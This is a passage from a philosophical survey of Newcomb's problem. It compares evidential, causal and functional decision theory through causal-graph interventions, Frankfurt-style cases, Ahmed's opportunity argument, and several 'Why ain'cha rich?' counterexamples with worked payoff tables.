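| Those with the same information | One-box | Pay | Pay |
| Those whose box, program or house is in the same state | Two-box | Pay | Refuse |

The rows match the recommendations of FDT, EDT and CDT respectively. A one-boxer who wants to pay the blackmailer can argue that an agent should compare herself only with people who know what she knows. But by that standard she should pay for the termite letter too, which looks like a mistake. If she compares policies across everyone, she avoids that mistake but must refuse a sufficiently accurate blackmailer even when she knows that refusing will ruin her.

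The termite letter helps one-boxers answer David Lewis, who used Newcomb's problem to accuse EDT of recommending that people "manage the news". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) accept his charge against EDT but reject Newcomb's problem as an example of it, because FDT and a rival called Cohesive Decision Theory also recommend one box. A one-boxer can therefore reject EDT for recommending payment to the termite predictor, but she must explain why the contents of the box depend on her decision in a way that the termites do not.

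## Choices that are forced from outside

The stranger and the blackmailer both leave the agent to decide what to do. Suppose instead that someone grabs her hand and pushes it onto both boxes, or that a device tosses a coin and moves her hand according to the result. Her reasoning then doesn't determine what she does, and her act may no longer be evidence about the prediction.

Philosophers often describe such cases with a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. In Newcomb's problem the graph has two branches:

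disposition → forecast → contents of the opaque box → winnings

disposition → act → winnings

The causal graph has no arrow between the forecast and the act. Stern (2016) argues for a similar graph by elimination in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*. The act comes too late to cause the forecast, and the predictor forecasts the act without controlling it, so the correlation between forecast and act must come from a common cause, such as the agent's earlier state of mind.

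### Conditioning on an act and setting it

An intervention on the act cuts the arrow from the agent's disposition to the act and leaves the other arrows in place. The outside cause must be independent of everything in the graph that the act doesn't affect. A push counts as an intervention only if the person pushing took no account of the agent's disposition and the predictor didn't foresee the push. If the predictor foresaw it, the push influences both the forecast and the act, so they remain correlated. Threats and phone calls are at most "soft" interventions, which influence a variable without cutting its dependence on its usual causes.

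In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz explains the idea with a controlled trial. People who take some substance may get a disease less often only because they care more about their health and also exercise. If researchers pay a random group to take it, the correlation should disappear, because being in that group is no sign of caring about one's health.

Forcing agents' choices by coin toss would be the same kind of trial for Newcomb's problem. Suppose that half of all agents are disposed to one-box and that the predictor reads dispositions with an accuracy of 0.99. Conditioning on one-boxing gives the probability of the million given that an agent one-boxes, which is 0.99 if nothing interferes. Setting the act to one-boxing gives the probability of the million if an intervention made her one-box, which is 0.5, the proportion of full boxes in the whole population.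 The first probability leads to EDT's values for the standard problem, and the second to CDT's values for an agent who starts at even odds.

### Do the two theories disagree only about causes?

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek used this contrast to argue that much of the debate between CDT and EDT is misplaced. They think both sides can calculate expected value from conditional probabilities but condition on different events. A one-boxer conditions on taking one box, while a two-boxer conditions on an intervention that makes her take one box. In a passage that Stern quotes, they say that the two sides share normative principles but disagree about whether an intervention occurs when someone decides. Followers of CDT think one does.

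Stern points out in *Decision and Intervention* (2019) that Glymour and Meek take no stand on which of these an agent should believe. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, argued from common sense that she should regard herself as intervening in every genuine decision. Hitchcock extended the analysis to stranger cases, such as those with crystal balls and time travellers, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016). According to Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Hitchcock thinks we should use causal models to make explicit both our assumptions about a problem's causal structure and the question we are asking. This is useful for Newcomb's problem because "How likely is the million if I take one box?" could be a question about conditioning or about setting.

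Glymour and Meek's diagnosis is doubtful, though, as an account of what two-boxers believe. Stern observes in *The Chances of Choices* that an agent who regards her choice as an intervention must think the predictor couldn't have predicted it, which she has no reason to believe. He describes a two-boxer who concedes this but says that only interventions are genuine choices, and that the norms of rationality apply only to genuine choices. She concludes that she should decide as if she were intervening, even though she probably isn't. This defence is consistent, but it requires the agent to disregard the situation she is most likely to be in, and a one-boxer needn't accept such a demanding definition of choice.

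### Why the predictor makes mistakes

Stern argues that whether an agent should regard herself as intervening depends on the source of the predictor's errors. If the predictor couldn't be wrong, nothing can move the act independently of the disposition, so she can't intervene. The same is true if the predictor is right 95% of the time and its errors are due to irreducible chance. In a third case, the predictor errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The errors then have an outside cause, but the agent doesn't control the air pressure, so her decision still isn't an intervention. Stern thinks she should follow EDT in all three cases.

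An agent who doesn't know what explains the predictor's errors may be unsure whether her choice is an intervention. Stern imagines 100 agents, ten of whom have temporarily received libertarian free will without knowing it, so earlier causes don't determine their choices. The predictor is right about the other 90 and about half of these ten, which makes it 95% accurate overall. Each agent should be 10% confident that her choice is an intervention.

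One might then average the values from conditioning and setting, weighted by that confidence. For a predictor that is 95% accurate, Stern calculates that the average favours two-boxing only if the agent is more than 899/900 (about 99.9%) confident that she is intervening. In the example with 100 agents, however, the predictor is always right about those who don't intervene, so using 95% for them would count its errors twice.

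Stern rejects the simple average for another reason. Moriah wants to dye her skin yellowish for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but she knows that it has no influence on her plan. She is less sure about an obsession with Halloween, which tends to give children yellowish skin and get them ostracized, and which may be influencing her now. Her choice is therefore an intervention with respect to iron deficiency, but may not be one with respect to the obsession. The simple average would give her a reason to worry about fatigue as well as ostracism. Stern's own rule treats her intention as evidence about the obsession, to the extent that she thinks the obsession may be causing it, and never as evidence about iron deficiency.

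Stern's rule has an awkward consequence in the smoking case, where a gene causes cancer and may also influence the agent's intention to smoke. The rule gives her some reason not to smoke, even though smoking does no harm. Stern accepts this, although it contradicts a nearly universal view. He suggests that people hold that view because they assume by default that they are intervening. On that assumption, smoking is better whether or not they have the gene, so nothing prompts them to question the assumption. This explanation may be right, but anyone confident that the agent should smoke can reasonably treat the consequence as evidence against the rule.

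Stern holds that an agent who can't intervene may still have something to decide. This follows the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that the only freedom that matters here is being able to rule out that she will try to take one box and be unable to avoid taking both. If she will do whatever she decides to do, and doesn't yet know what that will be, she has a decision to make. She has this freedom even if the predictor is perfect, but loses it if someone pushes her hand.

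### Why a well-predicted choice isn't an intervention

Schwarz thinks interventions are the wrong way to model the agent's choice. Suppose the agent's disposition fully determines what she does, and the predictor sometimes errs only because its evidence about her disposition is imperfect. Then her act has no outside cause that could serve as an intervention. She still has a choice, just as a robot without libertarian free will can face a decision.

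An intervention needn't be a choice. Random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles could make her take one box, independently of her disposition. But she has no control over these fluctuations, and it would be odd to decide between the boxes by asking what she should expect if her muscles twitched. In *IDT again*, Schwarz adds that the agent should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides, so her decision can hardly be an outside cause.

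He also develops a problem, first raised by Stern, that arises even if an intervention does occur. His example is about smoking, but it works for boxes too. Suppose there are two kinds of room, and the agent thinks that she is equally likely to be in either. In one kind, 90% of the opaque boxes are full, and a device moves agents' hands according to a coin weighted to pick one-boxing 90% of the time. In the other, both figures are 10%. The coin is independent of the contents of the box in each kind of room. But if it makes her one-box, she is probably in the first kind, and her probability that the box is full should be

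0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If the coin makes her take both boxes, the probability that the opaque box contains the million is 0.18. Conditioning on the intervention gives an expected payoff of $820,000 for taking one box and $181,000 for taking both, even though she is certain that the coin has no effect on what is in the box. To get CDT's verdict, she has to keep her probabilities for the two kinds of room fixed when she compares the acts.

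These objections are to Glymour and Meek's diagnosis, not to two-boxing. CDT can compare the two acts without mentioning interventions, first assuming that the box is full and then that it is empty. Schwarz favours this older method, which he credits to David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, although he later found it hard to express in orthodox causal models. Followers of CDT who do imagine an intervention can use it to isolate what the act causes, without claiming anything about where the act comes from. A one-boxer therefore can't refute them by pointing out that the agent isn't really intervening.

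### A coin that may have decided

Now suppose the agent knows that an intervention may really have occurred. With probability r, a device replaces her decision with the result of a fair coin toss, and she can't tell when this happens. Otherwise she acts on her disposition. As before, half of all agents are disposed to one-box, and the predictor reads dispositions with 0.99 accuracy but ignores the device.

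If an agent one-boxes, the probability that she was disposed to do so is 1 − r/2, because the coin decided with probability r, and half the agents it made one-box were disposed to two-box. The probabilities of a one-boxing forecast given each act, a and b, are therefore:

a = 0.99(1 − r/2) + 0.01(r/2) = 0.99 − 0.49r

b = 0.01(1 − r/2) + 0.99(r/2) = 0.01 + 0.49r

a − b = 0.98(1 − r)

EDT recommends one-boxing if this gap exceeds 0.001, that is, if r is below 979/980, or about 0.99898.

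| Probability r that the coin decided | EDT's value for one-boxing | EDT's value for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | $745,000 | $256,000 |
| 0.9 | $549,000 | $452,000 |
| 0.99 | $504,900 | $496,100 |
| 0.999 | $500,490 | $500,510 |

The gap is the same as for an event that the predictor may have missed, with 1 − r in place of p. So EDT still recommends taking one box to an agent who thinks there is a 99% chance that the coin determined her choice. CDT recommends taking both boxes at every value of r.

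The even split between dispositions makes the threshold especially high. If only 1% of agents are disposed to one-box, most agents who one-box at a high r do so because of the coin, and the threshold falls to about 0.974. The calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't know her own disposition. If she did know it, her act would give her no further evidence about the forecast.

If she learns that the coin determined what she takes, r is 1 for her and the gap is zero. Taking both boxes is then better news than taking one, by exactly $1,000. EDT and CDT agree about which result she should hope for, but neither theory recommends an action, because she isn't choosing.

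It also matters where the device acts. Suppose it leaves her decision alone and only moves her hand afterwards, with probability r. Her decision is then as good a sign of her disposition as it ever was:

Deciding to one-box: 0.99m + (r/2)k

Deciding to two-box: 0.01m + (1 − r/2)k

Whatever r is, EDT recommends deciding to one-box. Even if the device always moves her hand, so that her decision has no effect on anything, deciding to one-box is worth $980,000 more to her as news than deciding to two-box. A follower of CDT would be indifferent in that case, which seems more sensible.

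Stern's uncertainty about intervening, by contrast, concerns only what causes the agent's intention. He assumes that she will do what she intends. FDT recommends one-boxing in both versions, because the predictor modelled the decision procedure whose output she determines, and the coin doesn't change that output.

### Setting the theory instead of the act

An intervention could also occur further back in the graph. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a policy-maker who wants the highest average winnings and could make a whole population follow one decision theory, for example through education. His model has an arrow from an agent's decision theory to the forecast because he believes this fits the standard problem. The predictor might pick up signs of the theory from the agent's eye movements, body language or neural activity.

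Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise if the policy-maker made everyone follow CDT instead of EDT. Sjölander shows that CDT produces higher winnings if

Δ < k/m = 0.001.

The threshold is the same as in EDT's condition for one-boxing, but Δ measures what the theory causes, while a − b measures what the act indicates, and the two can differ completely. If the policy-maker changes people's theory before the examination, Δ could be 0.98, and a population that follows EDT would be better off by $979,000 per person. If she changes it during the interval, Δ is zero, and a population that follows CDT is better off by $1,000 per person.

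Many two-boxers would accept both results. They already agree that being a one-boxer when the predictor examines you makes you more money, and they can say that Sjölander's policy-maker is choosing what sort of people to produce, which the agent in front of the boxes isn't doing. Sjölander's standard is well defined, but it can't show that an individual should judge her act by it.

### The argument from forced two-boxing

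Suppose an agent was about to take one box when somebody pushed her hand onto both, and the predictor hadn't foreseen the push. The million is almost certainly there, and she leaves with $1,000 more than she would have without the push. A two-boxer might argue that if taking both boxes was good for her when she had no choice, she should have taken both freely.

With R = 0.99 and an unforeseen push, the average winnings are:

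| | Disposed to one-box | Disposed to two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Someone pushes her hand onto one box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Someone pushes her hand onto both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

In each column, being pushed into taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than being pushed into taking only one. A one-boxer should concede that this is the causal effect of the act. But if nobody interferes, agents who take both boxes average $11,000. The push made the agent take both boxes without changing her disposition to take one. If she had taken both freely, that would have been strong evidence that she was disposed to take both and that the opaque box was empty. A follower of EDT can therefore prefer being pushed into taking both boxes to freely taking one, and still much prefer freely taking one to freely taking both.

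The two-boxer has to assume that a free act is as good as a forced act with the same effects. Followers of CDT believe this and followers of EDT deny it, so the argument begs the question, much as Pollock's argument about the genetic test did. Dummett, quoted by Stern, makes a related point. After one-boxing, the agent may be entitled to say that she would have got $1,001,000 if she had taken both. Dummett regards this as a remark about how we use such conditionals. He thinks that before she chooses, she would be a fool to ignore the high probability that she will get only $1,000 if she takes both.

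The argument also works only if the predictor did not take the push into account. If the predictor had, the box would almost certainly be empty. The agent would expect $11,000 instead of $990,000, so the push would have cost her $979,000.

A two-boxer can still object that it is odd for a one-boxer to welcome being pushed into taking both boxes but refuse to take them by choice. The two-boxer might ask whether the one-boxer would pay a bystander $500 to push her hand. EDT recommends against it, because paying would be the one-boxer's own choice, and a predictor good at foreseeing her choices would probably have foreseen that one too. She can be glad of a push only if she did nothing to bring it about. This is consistent, but it will seem perverse to anyone who thinks the extra $1,000 is equally worth having however she comes to take it.

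## Interveners who act on an early sign of the choice

An intervener could watch for an early sign of the agent's choice and step in only if it was going to be the wrong one, rather than push her hand regardless of what she was about to do. Philosophers of free will have discussed such interveners since 1969, and Ahmed uses them to attack the two-boxer's opportunity defence.

### The wealth argument and the opportunity defence

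One-boxers sometimes put the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument in terms of expected returns. One-boxing has the higher expected return, they say, and it is rational to choose the act with the highest expected return. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, points out that this begs the question, because an act's expected return in this sense is simply its value under EDT. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation:

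1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are richer on average than people who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice in this problem and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. So EDT gives rational advice in this problem and CDT gives irrational advice.

Both sides accept the first premise. The opportunity defence offers a different explanation of the gap in wealth:

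1. Nothing that anyone does when choosing can change what is in the opaque box.
2. Most one-boxers had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most two-boxers had a choice between nothing and $1,000.
3. So most two-boxers never had an opportunity to get more than $1,000.
4. Doing worse because of worse opportunities is no sign of having chosen badly.

Wells illustrates the last step with a case he calls Bluecomb, in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box for anyone with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to one-box and others to two-box, the one-boxers will be far richer, but only because of their eyes. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is no different if the predictor scans for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have.

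The parallel isn't perfect. As Wells notes, even EDT recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb, because the agent knows the colour of her own eyes. In Newcomb's problem, she presumably doesn't know whether she has the neural property, and the predictor looks for it only because it indicates what she will choose. So a one-boxer can accept the verdict on Bluecomb and still resist the one on Newcomb's problem. Ahmed instead asks what it means to have an opportunity.

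### Frankfurt cases

Harry Frankfurt wanted to refute the principle that a person is responsible for doing something only if he could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is prepared to make him do it, but would rather not reveal his intentions. He waits for Jones to decide. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt held that Jones is responsible for the action even though he couldn't have avoided it.

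A critic can reply that Jones could have decided otherwise, or tried to do otherwise, before Black intervened. Frankfurt's defenders therefore had Black act earlier. In a version by the philosopher John Martin Fischer, set in the 2008 US presidential election, Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones showed any inclination to vote for McCain, a computer would use the chip to make him decide to vote for Obama. Jones votes for Obama on his own. It seems he couldn't even have chosen to vote for McCain.

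(Black's interference wouldn't be an intervention in the causal-graph sense, since it would depend on the state of Jones's brain.)

### Ahmed's four cases

Ahmed turns Fischer's example into a Newcomb problem by changing one thing at a time. In each of the four cases, Jones has two buttons, M and O, which stand for McCain and Obama in the first three. He can't choose M unless his brain shows a certain pattern, N*, in the seven seconds or so beforehand, but he might show N* and still choose O. A chip in his brain would detect N*, but the pattern never appears in any of the cases, and Jones always presses O.

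| Case | What would happen if the chip detected N* | Ahmed's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Black makes Jones choose Obama and vote for him | Jones has no opportunity to vote for McCain |
| F2 | The chip alerts Black, who can't do anything | Jones has an opportunity to vote for McCain |
| F3 | Black alters the voting machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama | Jones has an opportunity to press M, but none to record a vote for McCain |
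| F4 | Black alters a payment machine so that both buttons bring Jones $1,000,000 | Jones has an opportunity to press M, but none to press M without getting $1,000,000 |

Ahmed reaches his verdict on F1 because Black ensures that the conditions for a McCain vote never occur together. Jones can vote for McCain only if N* appears and Black then leaves him alone, but Black intervenes whenever N* appears. In F2 the chip only records what happens, so Jones has whatever opportunities he would have had without it.

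F3 combines features of both. Black still prevents the conditions for a McCain vote from occurring together, because the machine will not work normally if N* appears. But he does nothing to Jones, who remains free to press either button.

In F4 the machine transfers money instead of recording votes. Pressing O pays $1,000, and pressing M normally pays nothing. Black wants to reward restraint, so he has arranged that anyone who presses M gets a million. Jones knows all of this. His payoffs are:

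| | Black detects N* | Black doesn't detect N* |
|---|---|---|
| Jones presses M | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Jones presses O | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with M as one-boxing and O as two-boxing. Whether N* has appeared is already settled when Jones presses a button, so CDT recommends O. EDT uses the probability that Black has detected N* given the button Jones presses. This probability is 1 if he presses M. If it is b when he presses O, then M is worth $1,000,000 and O is worth b × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so EDT recommends M as long as b is below 0.999. EDT would still recommend M even if Black mistakenly paid the million to 99.8% of the people who press O.

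### Did Jones have a chance of the million?

Jones leaves with $1,000. If he offers the opportunity defence, Ahmed answers:

1. Jones had an opportunity to press M.
2. He had no opportunity to press M without getting the million.
3. So he had an opportunity to get the million.

The inference relies on the principle that if you can achieve one thing, and can't achieve it without another, then you can achieve the other. Ahmed derives this principle from K, the weakest of the standard systems of modal logic. The argument's premises are open to attack, and the second premise depends on the verdict about F1. Ahmed therefore claims only that if Black deprives Jones of any opportunity to vote for McCain in F1, then Jones had an opportunity to get the million in F4, and the opportunity defence fails there.

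One might object that Jones had no opportunity to press M, because he couldn't choose M without N*, which hadn't appeared. Ahmed replies that a person's own brain state may not take away his opportunities the way outside interference does, a view he finds in Daniel Dennett. Besides, Jones could have waited, and N* might have appeared later. Ahmed also suggests, more tentatively, that N* needn't be necessary for pressing M. If N* precedes most presses of M and sufficiently fewer presses of O, the case is still a Newcomb problem, but nothing in Jones's past rules out his pressing M.

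This last suggestion protects the first premise but weakens the second, since Jones might now press M and get nothing. Ahmed responds that Black can remove an opportunity just by making an outcome unlikely enough, as with the man behind the combination lock.

But "sufficiently unlikely" can't mean one chance in a hundred. A man who could open the lock on one attempt in a hundred would have some opportunity to leave, and Ahmed grants that anyone who can buy a ticket in a fair lottery has an opportunity to win. He treats the lock differently because guessing the combination would suggest collusion, while winning a lottery wouldn't. But a predictor with R = 0.99 will occasionally leave a one-boxer with an empty box, and that wouldn't suggest collusion either. By Ahmed's test, his argument seems to apply only to predictors that almost never mispredict a one-boxer, while EDT recommends one box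 at any accuracy above 0.5005.

Another objection is that Jones could also wait. CDT might recommend waiting in case N* appears, and then F4 wouldn't be a Newcomb problem. Ahmed replies that followers of CDT would either wait forever and get nothing, or eventually give up, press O and leave with $1,000. They would still be poorer than followers of EDT, and still couldn't say that they had lacked the opportunity to do better. He also doubts that waiting would help. If N* appears only within a fixed period before a choice, delaying the choice doesn't make N* more likely to appear, just as delaying a space capsule's descent doesn't make its parachute more likely to open a minute before landing.

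Jones might have a better plan than waiting, though. If he could bring on N* by leaning towards M, he could then press O and collect $1,001,000. Ahmed needs N* to be hard to produce this way, because otherwise followers of CDT would often end up richer.

The objection that most two-boxers will prefer concerns the word "opportunity". In F4, N* didn't appear. If we hold that fixed, Jones would have got nothing by pressing M. So he had what Ahmed calls a C-opportunity to press M without getting the million, and no C-opportunity to get the million. Ahmed accepts this but replies that Jones then also has a C-opportunity to vote for McCain in F1, because N* hadn't appeared there either and Black wouldn't have been interfering if Jones had chosen McCain. Anyone who makes this objection therefore has to reject the verdict on F1, and the conditional is still true.

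### What a two-boxer can concede

A two-boxer could reject the verdict on F1, but it is odd to say that Jones could have voted for McCain when Black had gone to such lengths to prevent it. She can avoid saying this by recognising both F-opportunities and C-opportunities. She can then say that Black takes away Jones's F-opportunity to vote for McCain in F1 and gives him an F-opportunity to get the million in F4, but that only C-opportunities matter to whether a choice is rational. Schwarz holds in *Why ain'cha rich?* that practical rationality is about making the best of one's situation, which includes what is already in the box.

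Ahmed doubts that lacking a C-opportunity is a good enough excuse. Suppose that Black has no chip and, as in Frankfurt's original example, waits until Jones has decided. If Jones decided on McCain, Black would force him to vote for Obama. Jones therefore lacks even a C-opportunity to vote for McCain, yet he seems responsible for voting for Obama if he does so wholeheartedly. Perhaps two-boxers are likewise responsible for being poorer. Ahmed offers this only as a sketch. He notes that Jones doesn't know about Black in this example, while two-boxers may know that they can't get the million.

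It also isn't clear that responsibility is the issue. A two-boxer can take full responsibility for choosing both boxes and deny only that her winnings show she chose badly. So she must answer Ahmed's argument by saying which kind of opportunity she means, but the argument doesn't show that she has picked the wrong kind.

### How well brain activity predicts a choice

Ahmed thinks an experimenter might be able to stage a version of F4. He cites a 2008 experiment by Soon and colleagues, who had people in a brain scanner watch a stream of letters and press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. Seven seconds before they decided, activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, carried information about which button they would press. An experimenter could pay $1,000 for pressing the right button and award $1 million whenever the scan indicated a left press. The analysis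 would not finish before the press, but the case would still be a Newcomb problem, since the $1 million would depend only on earlier brain activity.

The predictions in that experiment were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, at R = 0.6 pressing left is worth $600,000 under EDT and pressing right $401,000, so EDT recommends pressing left. But 40% of the people who pressed left would get nothing, so the experimenter would not have deprived participants of the opportunity to press left and miss the million. A laboratory could stage a Newcomb problem this way, but not one that supports Ahmed's argument. The participants also had no reason to prefer either button, and the sign that preceded their idle choices might not appear before a considered one.

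An early sign of a choice doesn't always mean the person will make it. In 2016 Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a computer to detect the electrical build-up that precedes a voluntary movement and signal people to stop when it appeared. People could still cancel the movement until about a fifth of a second before it began. An intervener who acted on the build-up would therefore sometimes be responding to a movement that the person went on to cancel.

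A study published in *Nature Neuroscience* in September 2026 involved choices that required more thought. According to NDTV's *Brain Activity May Reveal Risky Decisions Before You Make Them*, researchers in California recorded from electrodes that six patients already had in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. The patients played a video game in which they decided whether to enter hallways containing bombs and treasure. They had six seconds for each decision, according to Infobae's *Dos zonas del cerebro compiten entre el riesgo y la evitación* (2026). Activity rose in one area before they took a risk and in another, about two centimetres away, before they avoided one. Nearly half a second before a patient acted, the researchers could tell from these signals what the patient would do.

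In the harder decisions, the two signals rose and fell several times before one won. If N* behaved like this, someone who wavered in F4 might show N* but still press O and leave with $1,001,000. That would raise b, but EDT would still recommend M unless more than 99.9% of the people who press O had wavered this way.

### A case in which EDT does worse

Wells thinks wealth can be good evidence of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities. He describes a case in which they do, and followers of EDT end up poorer.

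A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice in a box. The agent must take the box, but she can take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying has no effect on what is inside. After the distributor has finished, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay and then sets a light:

- If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects her to take it for free, the light goes on.
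- If the box contains the invoice and the predictor expects her to pay, the light stays off.
- Otherwise, the predictor tosses a coin to decide.

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay a fee of $2,000 to choose without looking.

Paying for the box always leaves her $3,000 worse off than taking it for free, so a follower of CDT looks at the light, ignores it and takes the box for free. She gains $1,000 on average. For a follower of EDT who looks, the expected values at R = 0.99 are roughly:

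| | Pays $3,000 for the box | Takes it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $2,900 | $2,700 |
| Light off | −$3,700 | −$3,900 |

If the light is on and she pays, the predictor probably expected her to pay, and in that case the light can be on only if the box contains the cheque. If she instead takes the box for free, the chance that it contains the invoice is about one in three. Similar reasoning applies if the light is off, so EDT recommends paying in both cases.

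Before she looks, however, she prefers under EDT to take the box for free, since that is worth $1,000 on average and paying for it is worth −$2,000. She can foresee that she will pay for the box if she looks, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking. She then takes the box for free, for an average net loss of $1,000. Her friend who follows CDT is $2,000 better off each time. The EDT follower can't offer the opportunity defence, because a fair coin settled the contents of everyone's box before the predictor did anything.

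Paying is better whether the light is on or off, yet worse overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when one combines the groups. About three-quarters of the people who take the box for free see the light on, compared with about a quarter of those who pay. In both populations, half the boxes contain the cheque. The people who pay look slightly better in each row because of how the predictor has sorted them between the rows.

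### Replies on behalf of EDT

A defender of EDT can say that the agent loses money only because she can't bind herself. If she could commit at the start to taking the box for free, she would do so, skip the fee and do as well as anyone. Wells replies that followers of CDT can't bind themselves either and still do better, so this inability doesn't explain the difference.

According to Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Ahmed replied in 2020 that the two agents aren't in the same situation when they decide whether to look, because one expects to follow EDT afterwards and the other expects to follow CDT. Weatherson answers that the agents' expectations also differ in Newcomb's problem, where someone who follows CDT expects the opaque box to be empty and someone who follows EDT expects it to be full. If that makes comparing their wealth unfair, the original "Why ain'cha rich?"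 argument is unfair too.

The defender of EDT might instead compare only people who saw the light in the same state, on or off. In both groups, those who paid are richer on average. This is consistent with her argument in Newcomb's problem, which also compares people who have the same information. But before looking at the light, she pays $2,000 to avoid acting on that comparison, which is awkward if she believes the comparison shows what is rational.

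### Weatherson's signalling game

Weatherson offers a case of his own that doesn't depend on what agents expect to do later. A fair coin lands where the agent can see it but a demon can't. The agent announces "Up" or "Down", and the demon, who wants to be right, guesses how the coin landed. The demon has also predicted, almost perfectly, what the agent would announce after heads and after tails. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are:

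| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, agent says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, agent says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, agent says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, agent says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

Every theory recommends "Up" after heads. The theories disagree about tails. If the demon expects "Up" either way, the announcement tells it nothing and it guesses at random. If it expects "Down" after tails, the announcement gives the coin away. The agent's expected payoffs after tails are therefore:

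| | Demon expected "Up" after tails | Demon expected "Down" after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent says "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| Agent says "Down" | 22 | 44 |

EDT assumes that the demon has predicted correctly, so it compares 34 with 44 and recommends "Down". An agent who follows EDT gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Gallow's version of CDT in effect adds up each row and recommends "Up", because 74 is more than 66. If an agent always says "Up", the demon can only guess, and her average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

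Other versions of CDT agree with EDT here, and Weatherson uses the case to show that the result depends on something irrelevant, not to argue for Gallow's version. If the payoff of 400 were only 50, the average under Gallow's theory would be 39.5, and followers of EDT would be richer. But that payoff arises only after heads, when both theories give the same advice, so changing it doesn't affect what either recommends after tails, the only case where they differ.

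Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. The argument concerns which theory would have been best to adopt at the start, and EDT doesn't evaluate acts that way. He leaves open whether defenders of theories such as FDT can use it. An agent who picks the most profitable plan before the toss would also say "Up" every time.

### Whose wealth counts?

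A defender of EDT can again restrict the comparison to people with the same information. After tails, those who say "Down" average 44 and those who say "Up" average 34. Schwarz reports that Ahmed responds this way to similar cases, including Arntzenius's betting case. On Ahmed's view, an option is foreseeably worse only if the agent could foresee this from the evidence she has when she chooses. With that restriction, the argument still favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and never counts against EDT.

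Schwarz objects that the restriction has this effect because it builds EDT into the test. EDT already judges an act by the average payoff of people who have the agent's evidence and perform that act. He prefers to compare people whose boxes have the same contents, but admits he has no neutral justification for this either. He concludes that all such arguments beg the question. This seems right about any argument that relies on the averages alone, because each side can pick the population in which its own advice pays best.

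A one-boxer could ask what a two-boxer is trying to achieve, instead of comparing people. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that someone who has decided to take both boxes has only one aim that she couldn't achieve equally well by taking one, which is to get more than she would get if she took one. According to the paper, such an aim can justify an act only if it combines with her beliefs to produce another aim that she can state without the word "would". Suppose a businessman wants to make more than his rival would have made in his place, and believes that the rival would have made $1,000,000. He then has the aim of making more than $1,000,000, which gives him a reason to turn down a deal worth $900,000. The two-boxer believes that her opaque box is empty, so her corresponding aim is to get more than nothing. But she can't deny that she will almost certainly get more than nothing if she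 takes one box.

The two-boxer can reply that she has a plain aim after all. She wants to leave with all the money in the two boxes, which she can do only by taking both. She can also question the last step. If she is nearly certain that the opaque box is empty, she will expect to find nothing by taking it alone, unless she treats her own choice as evidence about what the predictor did earlier. Followers of EDT think she should treat it that way when deciding, and followers of CDT think she shouldn't.

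## Information and bets that arrive before the choice

Suppose the back of the opaque box is glass and a friend of the agent sits behind it. He can see whether the million is there, and he wants her to leave with as much money as possible. Like the friend who helped to fill the boxes, he will favour two-boxing whatever he sees, and she can work this out without asking him. A defender of one-boxing therefore has to explain why she should act against the wishes of someone who wants what she wants and knows more than she does.

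The agent herself has only the predictor's record to go on. In Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), the predictor has often been right about her own choices and about those of similar people in this same situation, and has never been wrong as far as she knows. The paper also introduces an onlooker, and George Schlesinger used a different onlooker to defend two-boxing in 1974.

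A one-boxer can reply that the friend's advice depends on evidence the agent doesn't have. The friend has seen the contents, so her choice gives him no further evidence about them, and even by EDT's standard he should hope she takes both boxes. Her choice is still evidence for her, because she hasn't seen them. Before he looked, he was in the same position as she is, and by the same standard he should have hoped she would take only one box.

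So the friend changes his mind when he looks, and he could have known beforehand that he would do so whatever he saw. Two-boxers find this suspicious. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes Desire Reflection, the principle that a rational person can't foresee regretting her decision. He argues that EDT violates this principle and that CDT doesn't.

But it isn't always wise to follow advice that a better-informed friend would give in every case. A friend with a crystal ball would tell the student who thinks studying is wasted effort not to bother, whether he was going to pass or fail, and the student should ignore him. A two-boxer will answer that studying affects the result, while the agent's choice doesn't affect the box. One-boxers already accept that the choice doesn't affect the box, but deny that this settles the matter. Adding the onlooker makes the dominance argument more vivid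 but is unlikely to persuade anyone who has rejected it.

### Letting the agent look

Now suppose the agent can see into the opaque box herself. CDT recommends two-boxing, as before. EDT now recommends it too, because once she has seen the contents, her choice gives her no further evidence about them.

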